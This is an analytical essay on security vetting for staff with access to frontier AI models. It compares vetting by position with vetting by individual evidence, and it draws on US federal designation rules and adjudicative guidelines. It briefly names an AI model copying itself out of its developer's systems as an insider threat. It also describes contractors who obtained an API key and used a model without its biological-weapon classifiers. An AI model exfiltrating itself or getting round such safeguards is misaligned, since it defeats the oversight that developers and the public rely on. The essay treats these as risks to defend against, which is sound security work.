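# Security vetting of staff with access to frontier AI systems: by position or by individual evidence

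## Who can reach a frontier model, and two ways to decide who may

Security vetting is how an employer or a government decides whether to trust a person with something that could do serious damage if misused. Governments vet people before showing them classified information. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, now face a similar decision about their employees and contractors. They worry about insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it by choice, under pressure or for someone else.

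Position-based vetting sets checks and restrictions according to what anyone in a role could do, while individual-based vetting decides access on evidence about a particular person's conduct, ties and circumstances. Knowing what frontier AI companies are guarding and which of their staff can reach it helps show how the choice between them matters.

### Weights, and why theft differs from use

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, attributes the incentive to steal them to the high cost of training. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are two years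 old, but the reason to steal weights is still that running a stolen model costs far less than training one.

Most people who use a model, including most people inside the company, do so through an interface where they type a request and read the answer. The developer can log the exchange, screen it with classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and cancel the account. None of these controls apply to a copied model file, which the developer also cannot recall. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring stops mattering once a thief runs the model independently, and that the thief can also train away its built-in guardrails.

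Staff who work with a model every day don't need to be able to copy its weights. RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require free read access, so a company can have its staff work through interfaces that resist copying.

RAND also notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding a particular copy has no benefit. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic for keeping its Mythos 5 model invitation-only when, it claims, equally capable open models are freely available. If that is right, vetting staff with access to Mythos 5 improves security less than it appears to. But this objection does not apply to models more capable than any public one, and companies do hold such models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2,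 new alignment concerns* (2026).

### Four harms

Theft of weights gets most of the attention. Engineers with read access to the stored files are the obvious risk, but the administrators who run the permission system may be able to grant themselves the same access. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary text that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers both groups. Signatories commit to running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage such access. The security chapter applies only to what the Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

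An engineer who can alter the training data or the training run could sabotage a model without copying it, by leaving a hidden flaw that colleagues might not find for a long time. Signatories of the Code agree to check training data for signs of tampering.

Misuse means using the model for harm without taking a copy of it. Evaluators are well placed to do this because they need a model that doesn't refuse when they test whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Under the Code, evaluation teams receive the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version, where one exists. People who control the safeguards have similar power. Anthropic's public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with broader blocking classifiers. An employee who could switch those classifiers off would come close to turning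 Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use for roughly two weeks without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and a policy of vetting only the people who guard the weights would not have covered these contractors.

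The remaining harm is disclosure of secrets, which is the hardest to prevent because people can remember secrets and pass them on. RAND observes that a model's architecture, the structure fixed before training begins, is far less information than the weights, and that many more people need to know it. Staff who work with unreleased models also know what those models can do before outsiders know the models exist. Some disclosures are legitimate. Under the Code, one mark of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The vetting described here is not meant to treat such people as insider threats.

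The same role can enable one of these harms but not another. An evaluator who works through a monitored interface could misuse a model but not steal it. A data engineer might poison a training run without being able to access the finished weights. A researcher who knows the architecture can give away a valuable secret but do little else, whereas the administrator of the permission system may be able to cause nearly all of these harms while knowing very little machine learning. Different harms also need different precautions. A two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take or approve a sensitive action together, makes it hard for one engineer to copy weights but does not stop her from disclosing what she remembers.

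### How insiders entered the picture

Much of the vocabulary of AI security comes from the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop. These are amateurs (SL1), professional opportunists (SL2), cybercrime syndicates and insiders (SL3), the ordinary operations of the leading cyber-capable institutions (SL4), and the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions (SL5). Systems are not expected to stop insiders until SL3, although RAND named insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which listed employees among the attackers that one tier of its security had to withstand but placed "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

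RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. Nevo thinks a competent recruiter builds a story around what the employee already believes, such as that AI should be open to everyone or that its progress should slow down. Small favours follow, which the recruiter can later use as blackmail. Employers, he thinks, wrongly imagine a stranger offering millions, and they trust their staff to say no. The argument for continuous vetting, which means repeated automated checks of records and conduct after the company has granted access, is that an employee who was honest when hired can still be recruited in this way and become a thief.

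*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) extends the idea of an insider to AI systems themselves, and the Code counts a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. Background checks and reviews of debts or passports apply only to people.

### Two engineers with the same permissions

Suppose two engineers at an AI company can read the weights of an unreleased model. Only one of them owes a large sum to a foreign firm, and she has told nobody.

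Under position-based vetting, the company starts with what either engineer could do. It asks whether someone in that job could copy the weights alone, whether anyone would notice in time, and how bad the damage would be. Grading a role by the damage its holder could cause is formally called position designation, and the US government has a system for it. According to the official description, reprinted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assessors look at the duties of a position and the harm that misconduct in it might do, and the result determines how deeply the holder is investigated. Both engineers receive the same grade regardless of the debt, and the same restrictions, perhaps a two-person rule and close logging. If the lender pressures the engineer who owes the money, the company's protection is that she cannot take the weights by herself.

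Under individual-based vetting, an investigator looks for the debt and asks how large it is, whether the lender can demand repayment at any time, who is behind the firm, and why she did not mention it. Adjudication, the decision based on the collected evidence about whether a person may have access, then depends on the answers. Her silence may matter as much as the money, because the lender can threaten to expose the debt only if she has hidden it. Or there may be an ordinary explanation, such as a relative's business loan that she co-signed and forgot.

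The company can be wrong either way. Refusing her is a false positive if she would never have harmed anyone, and clearing her colleague is a false negative if he later sells the weights. How many mistakes of each kind to expect depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of harmful insiders among the people the company checks. That share is presumably very small.

The restrictions on the post apply even if nobody ever finds the debt. They also slow down the colleague, who has done nothing wrong. Individual-based vetting could spare him that, but only if the investigators find the relevant facts and judge them correctly, which is difficult.

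In practice, the two approaches are usually combined. Under the Code, a person's role determines whether they are checked, and the check examines them individually. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for a cross-industry group called the Security Level 5 Task Force, likewise propose giving every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL) before screening whoever fills it. There is still disagreement about how much should depend on the position and how much on evidence about the individual.

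### Hiring, eligibility and need

A company that talks about "clearing" someone may mean any of three decisions: whether to hire the person, whether the person is eligible for sensitive access, and whether the job needs that access. The answers can differ for the same person. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. The other employees had already been hired, and many might have passed a further check, but their work did not require access. Staff found the early version of the policy too blunt, since people had "either everything or nothing". A person familiar with the arrangements told the Financial Times that the company later told more people about the things they needed to know, but not about the rest (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

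A refusal means something different in each case. Turning down an applicant denies them a job, perhaps for reasons unconnected with security. Finding an employee ineligible is a judgement on that person, and it may affect her later. Deciding that a job does not need access to the weights involves no judgement of anyone's character. Companies that treat these three decisions as one may hold every new recruit to a standard that only a weight custodian needs to meet, or let a trusted veteran keep permissions that her current work no longer requires.

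Limiting access to staff who need it can also make a leak much less likely. Nevo asks his listeners to imagine a chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98% confident that each of them would not steal the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, the probability that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. With only ten equally trusted people, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%. The 98% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the employees act independently, which would not be true if one recruited another. Even so, a shorter list lowers the risk without anyone having to judge whether a particular employee is trustworthy. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "further controlling access to model weights", which a company can do by shortening the list in this way.

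### Nationality, and two meanings of presumption

Nationality fits neither approach. It is not part of a position. It can be mistaken for individual evidence because it is a fact about a person, but everyone with the same passport shares it, and it is not evidence of anything they have done. If the engineer with the hidden debt is American and her colleague is not, a rule based on nationality could deny him access and grant it to her.

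Such rules are nonetheless well established in American practice. The US government's standard security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, list citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers, along with clearances and background checks. US export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee.

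A rule of this sort works as a presumption, meaning a conclusion about a person that is drawn from a role or a group and stands until someone rebuts it. If no evidence could rebut it, it is a conclusive presumption. A presumption tied to a role can be one of suspicion, as when a company treats everyone who can copy weights as a possible thief until checks suggest otherwise, or one of trust, as when a founder or a chief scientist skips the checks that junior engineers undergo. The Code seems to have been written with the danger of such trust in mind, since its examples of insider threats include senior management and senior members of the research team.

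A restriction on a post need not involve a presumption of either kind. A bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without suspecting its cashiers, and an AI company can require two people to move its model weights without suspecting its staff. This is harder to say of a rule that makes everyone in a certain job disclose their private finances, and harder still of one that removes an engineer because of where she was born or whom she owes money. Which restrictions should follow from the role alone, and what should a company or a government have to show about the person before imposing others?

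## Grading positions by the harm they make possible

An employer that wants to restrict a post without judging its holder needs a way to measure the harm the post makes possible. The US government grades its own jobs this way, under rules that date back to a 1953 executive order. Those rules do not apply to an ordinary AI company, but a company can borrow the method.

### From duties to an investigation

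Two regulations in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) govern the grading. *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), or part 1400, covers harm to national security. *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements*, a section of part 731 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) last amended in June 2026, covers harm to the efficiency and integrity of government work. Most federal positions receive a grade under each.

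Agencies grade positions in four steps, using the online questionnaire behind OPM's *Position Designation Tool*. The grader starts from the job description and identifies any duties that affect national security, along with the damage someone could do through them. The second step identifies duties that require public trust, such as managing money or protecting public health. The grader then makes the adjustments listed in NBIS's *User Guide* to the tool, for the scope of the programme and for supervision and other controls. The last step produces the final grade and the investigation it requires. Under the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager does the grading and the human resources office validates the result.

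Supervision matters because it affects how much harm a person could do before anyone noticed. In the positions OPM classes as most closely supervised, a technical expert reviews everything the worker does. In those it classes as least supervised, a superior checks in occasionally and probably lacks the expertise to judge the work. This may also be true of some senior infrastructure engineers at AI companies.

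Under part 1400, a position counts as a national security position if its nature would let the holder do material harm to national security, even without access to classified information. Agencies sort these positions into three levels by the damage a holder could cause: "significant or serious" for noncritical-sensitive positions, "exceptionally grave" for critical-sensitive positions and "inestimable" for special-sensitive positions. OPM's definitions add little precision (exceptionally grave damage is "extremely serious harm"), so graders have to rely on the regulation's examples.

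Several of the 21 examples of critical-sensitive posts depend on what the holder could do alone. A post with major responsibility for critical infrastructure qualifies if its holder could compromise that infrastructure alone and undetected. So does a post whose holder could independently compromise dangerous pathogens or nuclear weapons designs. The job of auditing or investigating such posts can be critical-sensitive too. The example closest to a custodian of model weights is someone with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, including proprietary information, whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage.

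Under part 731, the agency also rates the position as high, moderate or low risk. High- and moderate-risk positions are called "public trust" positions. A critical-sensitive or special-sensitive position is automatically high risk, and a noncritical-sensitive position is moderate risk unless the agency raises the rating. Close supervision therefore cannot lower the risk rating of a critical-sensitive position. It may keep a position out of that category, though, because many of the examples in the category involve acting alone.

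The two grades together determine how deeply investigators look. The government is replacing five investigative tiers with three. The table combines the official tier mapping from *Personnel Vetting Basics* and the Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* with the prices that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2025) set for civilian agencies from October 2026.

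| Position grade | Old tier and price | New tier and price |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | Tier 1, $197 | Low, $197 |
| Non-sensitive, moderate-risk public trust | Tier 2, $455 | Moderate, $845 |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | Tier 3, $455 | Moderate, $845 |
| Non-sensitive, high-risk public trust | Tier 4, $4,460 | High, $6,000 |
| Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive | Tier 5, $5,890 | High, $6,000 |

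The new Moderate price includes some checks that used to cost extra, so the increase is smaller than it looks. Both sets of tiers are in use for now. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the FBI became the first agency to get approval for investigations under the new standards in April 2026, and all the others should offer them by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The new tiers are coarser, so someone in a high-risk post with no national security duties now undergoes the same tier of investigation as someone who reads the most closely held intelligence.

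An adjudicator then judges the findings against published guidelines. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that the number and type of checks in continuous vetting also depend on the position's risk. If a post moves to a higher risk level, part 731 lets the holder stay in it, and the agency should begin any deeper investigation within 14 days. Part 1400 is stricter when an agency regrades a post as more sensitive, because the agency must decide whether the holder may keep performing the sensitive duties during the investigation.

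### Which senior managers need a clearance

Private companies that do classified work come under separate rules, in part 117 of title 32. Under eCFR's *Procedures*, three officials must hold a clearance at the company's own level because of their posts: the senior management official, who is responsible for the whole facility and cannot delegate that responsibility; the facility security officer; and the official who runs the insider-threat programme. One person may hold the last two posts. The company's eligibility for classified work depends on theirs, according to eCFR, so a chief executive who filled the first role could not refuse to be investigated without putting the company's eligibility at risk.

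For other influential people, such as majority owners and directors with a say in classified contracts, the government agency overseeing the contractor can either require a clearance or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the governing board must affirm that the person does not need access, will not have it and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from it. The board must also affirm that the person's position would not enable them to harm the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. This last condition addresses the risk that a manager without access could still weaken the rules that protect classified information.

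When leadership changes, a new senior management official may be temporarily excluded from access while the government considers their clearance, provided that a cleared employee can carry out their security duties. The temporary exclusion resolution omits the promise about influence over policy. Temporary exclusion is not available for the security officer or the insider-threat official, whose posts always need a cleared holder. NRC's *Key personnel* makes a similar division for the nuclear sector: the senior manager and security officer must always hold a clearance, while other key officials must either hold one or accept exclusion.

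### Eight roles at an AI company

The next table applies the federal labels to eight jobs at an imaginary AI company that has an unreleased model whose theft or misuse could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The grades are illustrative, and no agency or company has assigned them. Most would be lower if freely available models were equally capable.

| Role | What the holder could do alone | Illustrative grade | What would change the grade |
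|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Alter an app and see some customer data, but reach the model only through a logged interface | Non-sensitive, moderate risk | Higher if she can read research code |
| Training researcher | Corrupt a training run, or give away unreleased methods | Critical-sensitive | Lower if colleagues must approve changes and she sees only part of the method |
| Inference engineer able to read weights | Copy the model | Critical-sensitive | Lower if copying takes two people |
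| Biological-weapons evaluator | Obtain dangerous help from a model that does not refuse | Critical-sensitive | Lower if someone reviews each session promptly |
| Safeguards engineer | Switch off the classifiers | Critical-sensitive | Lower if switching them off takes two people |
| Data-centre technician | Handle servers and disks without a login | Noncritical-sensitive | Higher if the disks are unencrypted |
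| Executive assistant | Read the chief executive's mail and board papers | Noncritical-sensitive | Lower if the mailbox holds no technical secrets |
| Chief executive | Order exceptions to the company's rules | Critical-sensitive | Very little, since the authority comes with the job |

An inference engineer maintains the servers that run the finished model. Her duties include reading the stored weights, so the harm she could do is to copy them. Colleagues review the code she writes, but perhaps nobody monitors which files she opens. Her post is therefore critical-sensitive, which makes it high risk and subject to a High-tier investigation. This would cost $6,000 at government prices. Initial high-risk investigations took an average of 82 days in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The company could order one for her only if she had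 classified work and a government sponsor. Otherwise, it would have to commission a private check.

The evaluator receives the same grade because he could misuse the model, and encrypting the weights would not prevent that. The grade determines how closely the company should examine him, but the company still has to choose precautions that suit the harm.

The grades for the technician and the assistant, whose titles suggest little power, are the least certain. An assistant who manages the chief executive's inbox may know more about an unreleased model than most engineers do, even if she has no technical training. One could still reasonably grade her post lower. The difference might not matter much in the new federal scheme, because moderate-risk and noncritical-sensitive posts lead to the same tier of investigation.

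The chief executive may never have logged in to the server that stores the weights, and the company could permanently deny him access to it. But the company could not honestly pass the contractors' exclusion resolution for him, because he can change the security policy or dismiss the person who enforces it.

### The case for grading posts

Grading the inference engineer's post does not require predicting whether she is honest. The investigation that follows does examine her, but the grade would be the same if someone else held the post. This is useful to a company that doubts its ability to judge character.

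The method also applies the same depth of checking to everyone who does the same job, whether they are a founder's old friend or a recruit nobody knows. It doesn't guarantee them the same result. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that people with similar backgrounds may receive different decisions from different agencies. But those differences arise when someone judges the person, after the position has been graded.

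An outsider can check a position's grade more easily than an impression of someone's character. An auditor needs the job description, the list of duties and the reasons for the grade, but nothing about the holder's debts or marriage. Federal agencies have a reason to keep these records in order, because OPM can issue unfavourable audit findings against an agency that cannot show it follows the standards, or withdraw its delegated authority.

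Grading positions can also save money. A company of 1,000 people that could buy federal investigations at the new prices would pay $6 million to put everyone through the High tier. If it instead graded 50 posts High, 150 Moderate and 800 Low, it would pay about $584,000. The 50 people who could do the most damage would still receive the same scrutiny, provided the company had picked the right 50 posts.

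### When the grade is wrong

Grading goes wrong when the job description omits something the holder can do. A Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026 suggests how easily this could happen at an AI company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to its code could see details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single repository. Its size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

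OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the weights. One of the sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Reuters also reported that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. The sources are anonymous, but their account is partly compatible with the company's, since the weights may have been well separated while a good deal of other valuable information was not.

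The product engineer's moderate-risk grade in the table assumes that she works on an app. If her login also opens research code, that grade is too low, because she could disclose much of what the training researcher knows. Nobody could tell this from her job title. She could also expose the code without being dishonest, because an intruder who takes over her account gets the same access. Broad permissions therefore make every careless employee a larger risk. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees in July and reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

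Graders can also grade a post too high. A manager who grades a post too low may have to answer for a leak, while nobody is likely to blame her for an unnecessary investigation. The consequence of a low grade is easy to see. NIH's *Position Designation Tool* explains to managers at the National Institutes of Health that the person in the post never undergoes the investigation the job calls for. The expense and delay caused by a high grade come in small amounts that nobody adds up. Unnecessarily moving 200 engineers from Moderate to High would cost about $1 million extra at federal prices. Each engineer would also wait roughly 25 days longer, based on the Performance Accountability Council's average of 57 days for moderate-risk investigations.

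Over-designation can also disadvantage employees. FedWeek, a news service for federal workers, noted when the 2015 rules appeared that a sensitive designation can limit an employee's right to have an outside body review disciplinary action, a limit that employees have challenged in court. OPM and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 24 of the 29 written comments as opposed to the rules. Under the rules for contractors, a company must keep its requests for clearances to the minimum it needs and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees" for future use. An AI company that gave everyone the top grade to be safe would be doing roughly what that rule forbids.

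Staff can also accumulate access as they change jobs. Suppose the inference engineer moves to the product team. Her new post is moderate risk, but she keeps her permission to read the weights unless someone removes it. A year later she helps the safeguards team for a few months, and she can now both copy the model and switch off its classifiers, a combination that appears in no job description. The federal provisions on changes of grade would not cover this, since they deal with people and posts that move to a higher grade. Part 1400 gave agencies two years from July 2015 to reassess existing positions and sets no later deadline. Classified access is better protected, because a clearance may become inactive when its holder moves to a job that does not need it. A company would have to build an equivalent protection for stored weights itself.

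Senior people can escape grading. Part 1400 is mandatory for senior executives with career appointments but not for those who serve on other terms, although other vetting rules may still cover them. In a private company, the head of security would have to tell someone who can dismiss him that her post is critical-sensitive and that she must hand over her financial records. The company can avoid this by formally excluding her from access, which is sometimes the right answer, since a director who never needs to see the model weights should not be able to. But the permission system also has to block her access, because a board resolution does not stop an administrator from granting it when she asks.

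### Grading permissions instead of titles

The usual remedy is to grade what an account can do and base the person's grade on that. The company lists its sensitive permissions, such as reading the weights, changing training data, using a model without classifiers, switching classifiers off and granting permissions to others. It grades each one by the damage someone could do with it alone. An employee's level is the highest grade among the permissions she holds, and the company raises it if two permissions together allow something that neither allows alone. This works with either the federal labels or the five SenL tiers that the Security Level 5 Task Force proposes.

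If grades followed access permissions, a product engineer's grade would rise on the day she gained access to research code, whatever her title. An engineer who could read the model weights and then changed teams would either lose that permission or keep a critical-sensitive grade, and someone would have to justify the choice. Permissions can also expire unless a manager renews them. Because software already records who can open what, a company could compare permissions with grades every night, far more often than it reviews job descriptions.

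Grading positions by the harm they make possible takes more work than it sounds. A company that has let permissions spread for years may not know what they all allow, particularly when one group of users contains another, or when an internal AI tool can read files that its user cannot. Investigations that take weeks are also poorly suited to grades that change quickly. If a server fails at midnight and the only engineer available lacks the right grade, the company cannot wait 82 days for an investigation. It could let her in for an hour with a colleague approving each step, which would limit what she can do without requiring an investigation first.

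Permissions also don't reflect a person's authority or knowledge. The chief executive's authority over other people does not appear in any access log, so the company still has to grade some posts by what their holders can order others to do. A researcher keeps her knowledge even after the company closes her account.

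## Collecting and judging evidence about a person

After grading a post by how much damage its holder could do, a company still has to decide whether a particular person may have the job, and to notice if that person later becomes a risk. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set out the US government's criteria for such decisions. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets vetting rules for the executive branch. The criteria cover everyone who needs classified information or holds a sensitive position, including contractors, and the Department of Energy also uses them for access to special nuclear material. An AI company that does no classified work can still copy much of the method.

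### From questionnaire to decision

An applicant first fills in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, about her finances, foreign travel and contacts, passports and any criminal charges. *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) quotes someone from industry who counted 74 yes-or-no questions. Investigators check the answers against records and often interview her, and the file then goes to an adjudicator.

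The adjudicator may approve an applicant only if access is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Reasonable doubt, which would acquit a defendant in a criminal court, is therefore enough to deny an applicant access. The government has in effect chosen to refuse some honest people so that it clears fewer dishonest ones.

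Under the whole-person method, the adjudicator considers all the reliable information available, favourable and unfavourable, and reaches what the Security Executive Agent calls "an overall common sense judgment". Thirteen guidelines, each on a different subject, list facts that raise a concern and facts that can mitigate it. The table gives examples of both.

| Guideline | A fact that raises concern | A fact that may mitigate it |
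|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | She supported a group that uses violence to influence the government | She did not know its unlawful aims and left when she learned of them |
| B. Foreign influence | Someone could put pressure on her through relatives or assets abroad | Her relatives' jobs and country make a conflict of interest unlikely |
| C. Foreign preference | She hid a foreign passport | Her second citizenship comes only from her birth or parents |
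| D. Sexual behaviour | Her conduct exposes her to blackmail | Nobody can use it against her any longer |
| E. Personal conduct | She left relevant facts off a security form | She corrected the form before anyone confronted her |
| F. Financial considerations | She cannot pay her debts, or has wealth she cannot explain | Illness or job loss caused the debts and she acted responsibly |
| G. Alcohol consumption | She drove while drunk | She completed treatment and has changed her habits |
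| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | She tested positive for an illegal drug | She has stopped and avoids the people she used it with |
| I. Psychological conditions | A psychologist thinks a condition may impair her judgement | Treatment controls it and she follows the treatment |
| J. Criminal conduct | There is credible evidence of a crime, even without a charge | Much time has passed and her record since is good |
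| K. Handling protected information | She opened files that her work did not require | Her training was poor or her instructions unclear |
| L. Outside activities | She works for a foreign organisation | A security office finds no conflict, or she gives up the work |
| M. Use of information technology | She entered a computer system without permission | The misuse was minor and only meant to get work done faster |

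Guidelines K and M would need the least rewriting for an AI company because they concern how people handle information and use computers at work. K already covers proprietary information as well as government secrets.

In judging a person's conduct, the adjudicator considers nine factors: how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, how old the person was, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, why they did it, whether it exposes them to pressure, and how likely they are to do it again. None of these has a fixed weight. A concern under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, and several small problems can together justify a refusal even if none would alone.

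A few rules leave adjudicators no discretion. Under the Bond Amendment of 2008, no agency may clear an unlawful user of a controlled substance, and no official can waive the ban. This is a conclusive presumption in a system that otherwise assesses people individually. It can surprise young applicants who have used marijuana where state law allows it, because federal law still prohibits the drug. People who were sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year face a similar bar on access to the most closely held information, but officials can waive it.

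### A researcher with three problems

Suppose a researcher called Nadia trains models at an AI company that has a government contract. She is a naturalised American. Her father and brother live in the country where she was born, she once consulted for a foreign robotics firm, and she owes $60,000. She disclosed all of this on her questionnaire.

Having relatives abroad does not disqualify Nadia. Under Guideline B, the adjudicator asks whether her contact with them creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure, tempt or manipulate her. The country matters, especially if it is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Suppose it is. Her father is a retired teacher and holds no official position. Her brother is a greater concern because he works for a state-controlled telecoms company, and an official could threaten his job. Nadia phones him every week, so she can't argue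 that the contact is casual and infrequent. But she can point to her life in the United States, where she has a husband, two children, a house and fourteen years of friendships. The adjudicator can count such "deep and longstanding relationships" as a reason to expect her to put American interests first.

Nadia's consulting contract lasted eight months and ended five years ago. Guideline L covers any work for a foreign organisation, paid or unpaid, because it can conflict with a person's security responsibilities, but Nadia no longer works for the firm. The investigator should find out whether she still has any ties to it. She holds share options worth about $3,000, which are probably too small to influence her. If they were worth $300,000, a large part of her savings would depend on a foreign company, and the adjudicator would have to treat them as a substantial foreign interest under Guideline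 B. If she had given the firm a previous employer's confidential research, that would also count against her under Guideline E, which covers the release of proprietary information.

Nadia's debt began when her husband lost his job and their son needed surgery. Debt is a concern under Guideline F partly because it may reveal poor judgement and partly because people who need money may do something illegal to get it. The guideline lists job loss and emergency expenses as mitigating causes, provided that the person acted responsibly. Nadia agreed a repayment plan and has kept to it for fourteen months.

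Because she disclosed the debt, no one can use it to blackmail her. Deliberately leaving a debt off the form would also raise a concern under Guideline E, and a hidden debt of $6,000 could well harm her more than the $60,000 she declared. If she had left it out, she could still have repaired much of the damage by correcting the form promptly, before an investigator asked about it.

Each fact looks manageable on its own, but the adjudicator also has to consider them together. A foreign intelligence service could approach Nadia through her old client, offer her a contract that would pay off the debt, and mention her brother's job if she hesitated. That approach would be harder if only one of the three facts were true. Her candour, her repayments and fourteen years without any other trouble count in her favour.

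A reasonable adjudicator could clear her with conditions, and another could refuse her because some doubt remains, without misreading the file or breaking any rule. The guidelines list the factors to consider but don't specify how many months of repayments would outweigh having a brother who works for a state-controlled company.

### Conditions, refusals and review

If the concern is too minor to justify a refusal, the adjudicator can approve Nadia with a warning about future incidents. If the evidence only partly mitigates a more serious concern, the adjudicator can attach a formal condition to the approval. The Security Executive Agent's examples include extra monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements and counselling. Nadia might have to submit a financial statement every six months until she has paid the debt. Her company could also require a colleague to approve any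 transfer of model weights she starts, which would use a control on the position to address a doubt about the person.

A waiver allows access despite a problem that would normally rule the person out, but only if the benefit clearly outweighs the security concern. Officials may be tempted to conclude that it does when the applicant has rare skills.

If the agency refuses Nadia, she gets at least the review available under Executive Order 12968. As issued in 1995, the order requires the agency to give her written reasons as far as national security permits, and it allows her to reply and to appeal to a panel. The guidelines themselves give her no right she could enforce in court, and the agency remains responsible for the final decision.

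### Why one check goes out of date

Suppose the agency clears Nadia in October 2026. Two years later her marriage ends and she stops repaying the debt. A year after that, her brother takes a job in a government ministry. The decision to clear her may have been correct, but most of the facts that supported it have changed.

The older American system, which Senator Mark Warner described at a March 2023 hearing (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Personnel Vetting Modernization*, 2024), would not have reviewed her file again for five years. British intervals are longer. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (2025), published by the London defence institute RUSI, Paul Martin notes that the standard Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years and that even the highest level can run for seven. Backlogs often stretch those periods further. Martin adds that a clean record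 proves little about how someone has behaved, let alone how they will behave.

Continuous vetting is meant to close this gap. Jason Miller, who chaired the council in charge of the American reforms, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the government had enrolled its entire national-security workforce in it. Martin nonetheless calls continuous evaluation "largely aspirational". They can both be right, because Martin means a running assessment of whether people remain trustworthy, and an automated search of records does much less than that. Such a search might find Nadia's missed payments once her lender reported them. Her brother's new job would not appear in any American database, so she would probably have to tell the agency about it herself.

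Cleared staff have some reason to report their own problems, because adjudicators consider whether a person volunteered the information, answered truthfully, sought help and is dealing with the problem. But someone who has already started to break the rules has stronger reasons to keep quiet. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, describes Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer with a top-secret clearance who worked as a contractor for the US Pacific Command. At 59 he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference, began an affair with her and gave her classified information. He had to declare his foreign contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He later received a prison sentence of more than seven years.

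### What known spies had in common

Herbig's study comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after a navy radioman turned out to have spied for about twenty years. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks and export violations. When they began offending, 138 of them, or about two-thirds, had passed vetting and held a security clearance. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown.

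This does not show that vetting is useless. Clearances give people access to secrets, so we should expect many people who sell secrets to have one, and the study cannot count the spies whom vetting kept out. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on their memory of classified information. An AI company that vets only the current staff who control its model weights could miss similar people, such as those employees' spouses or former staff.

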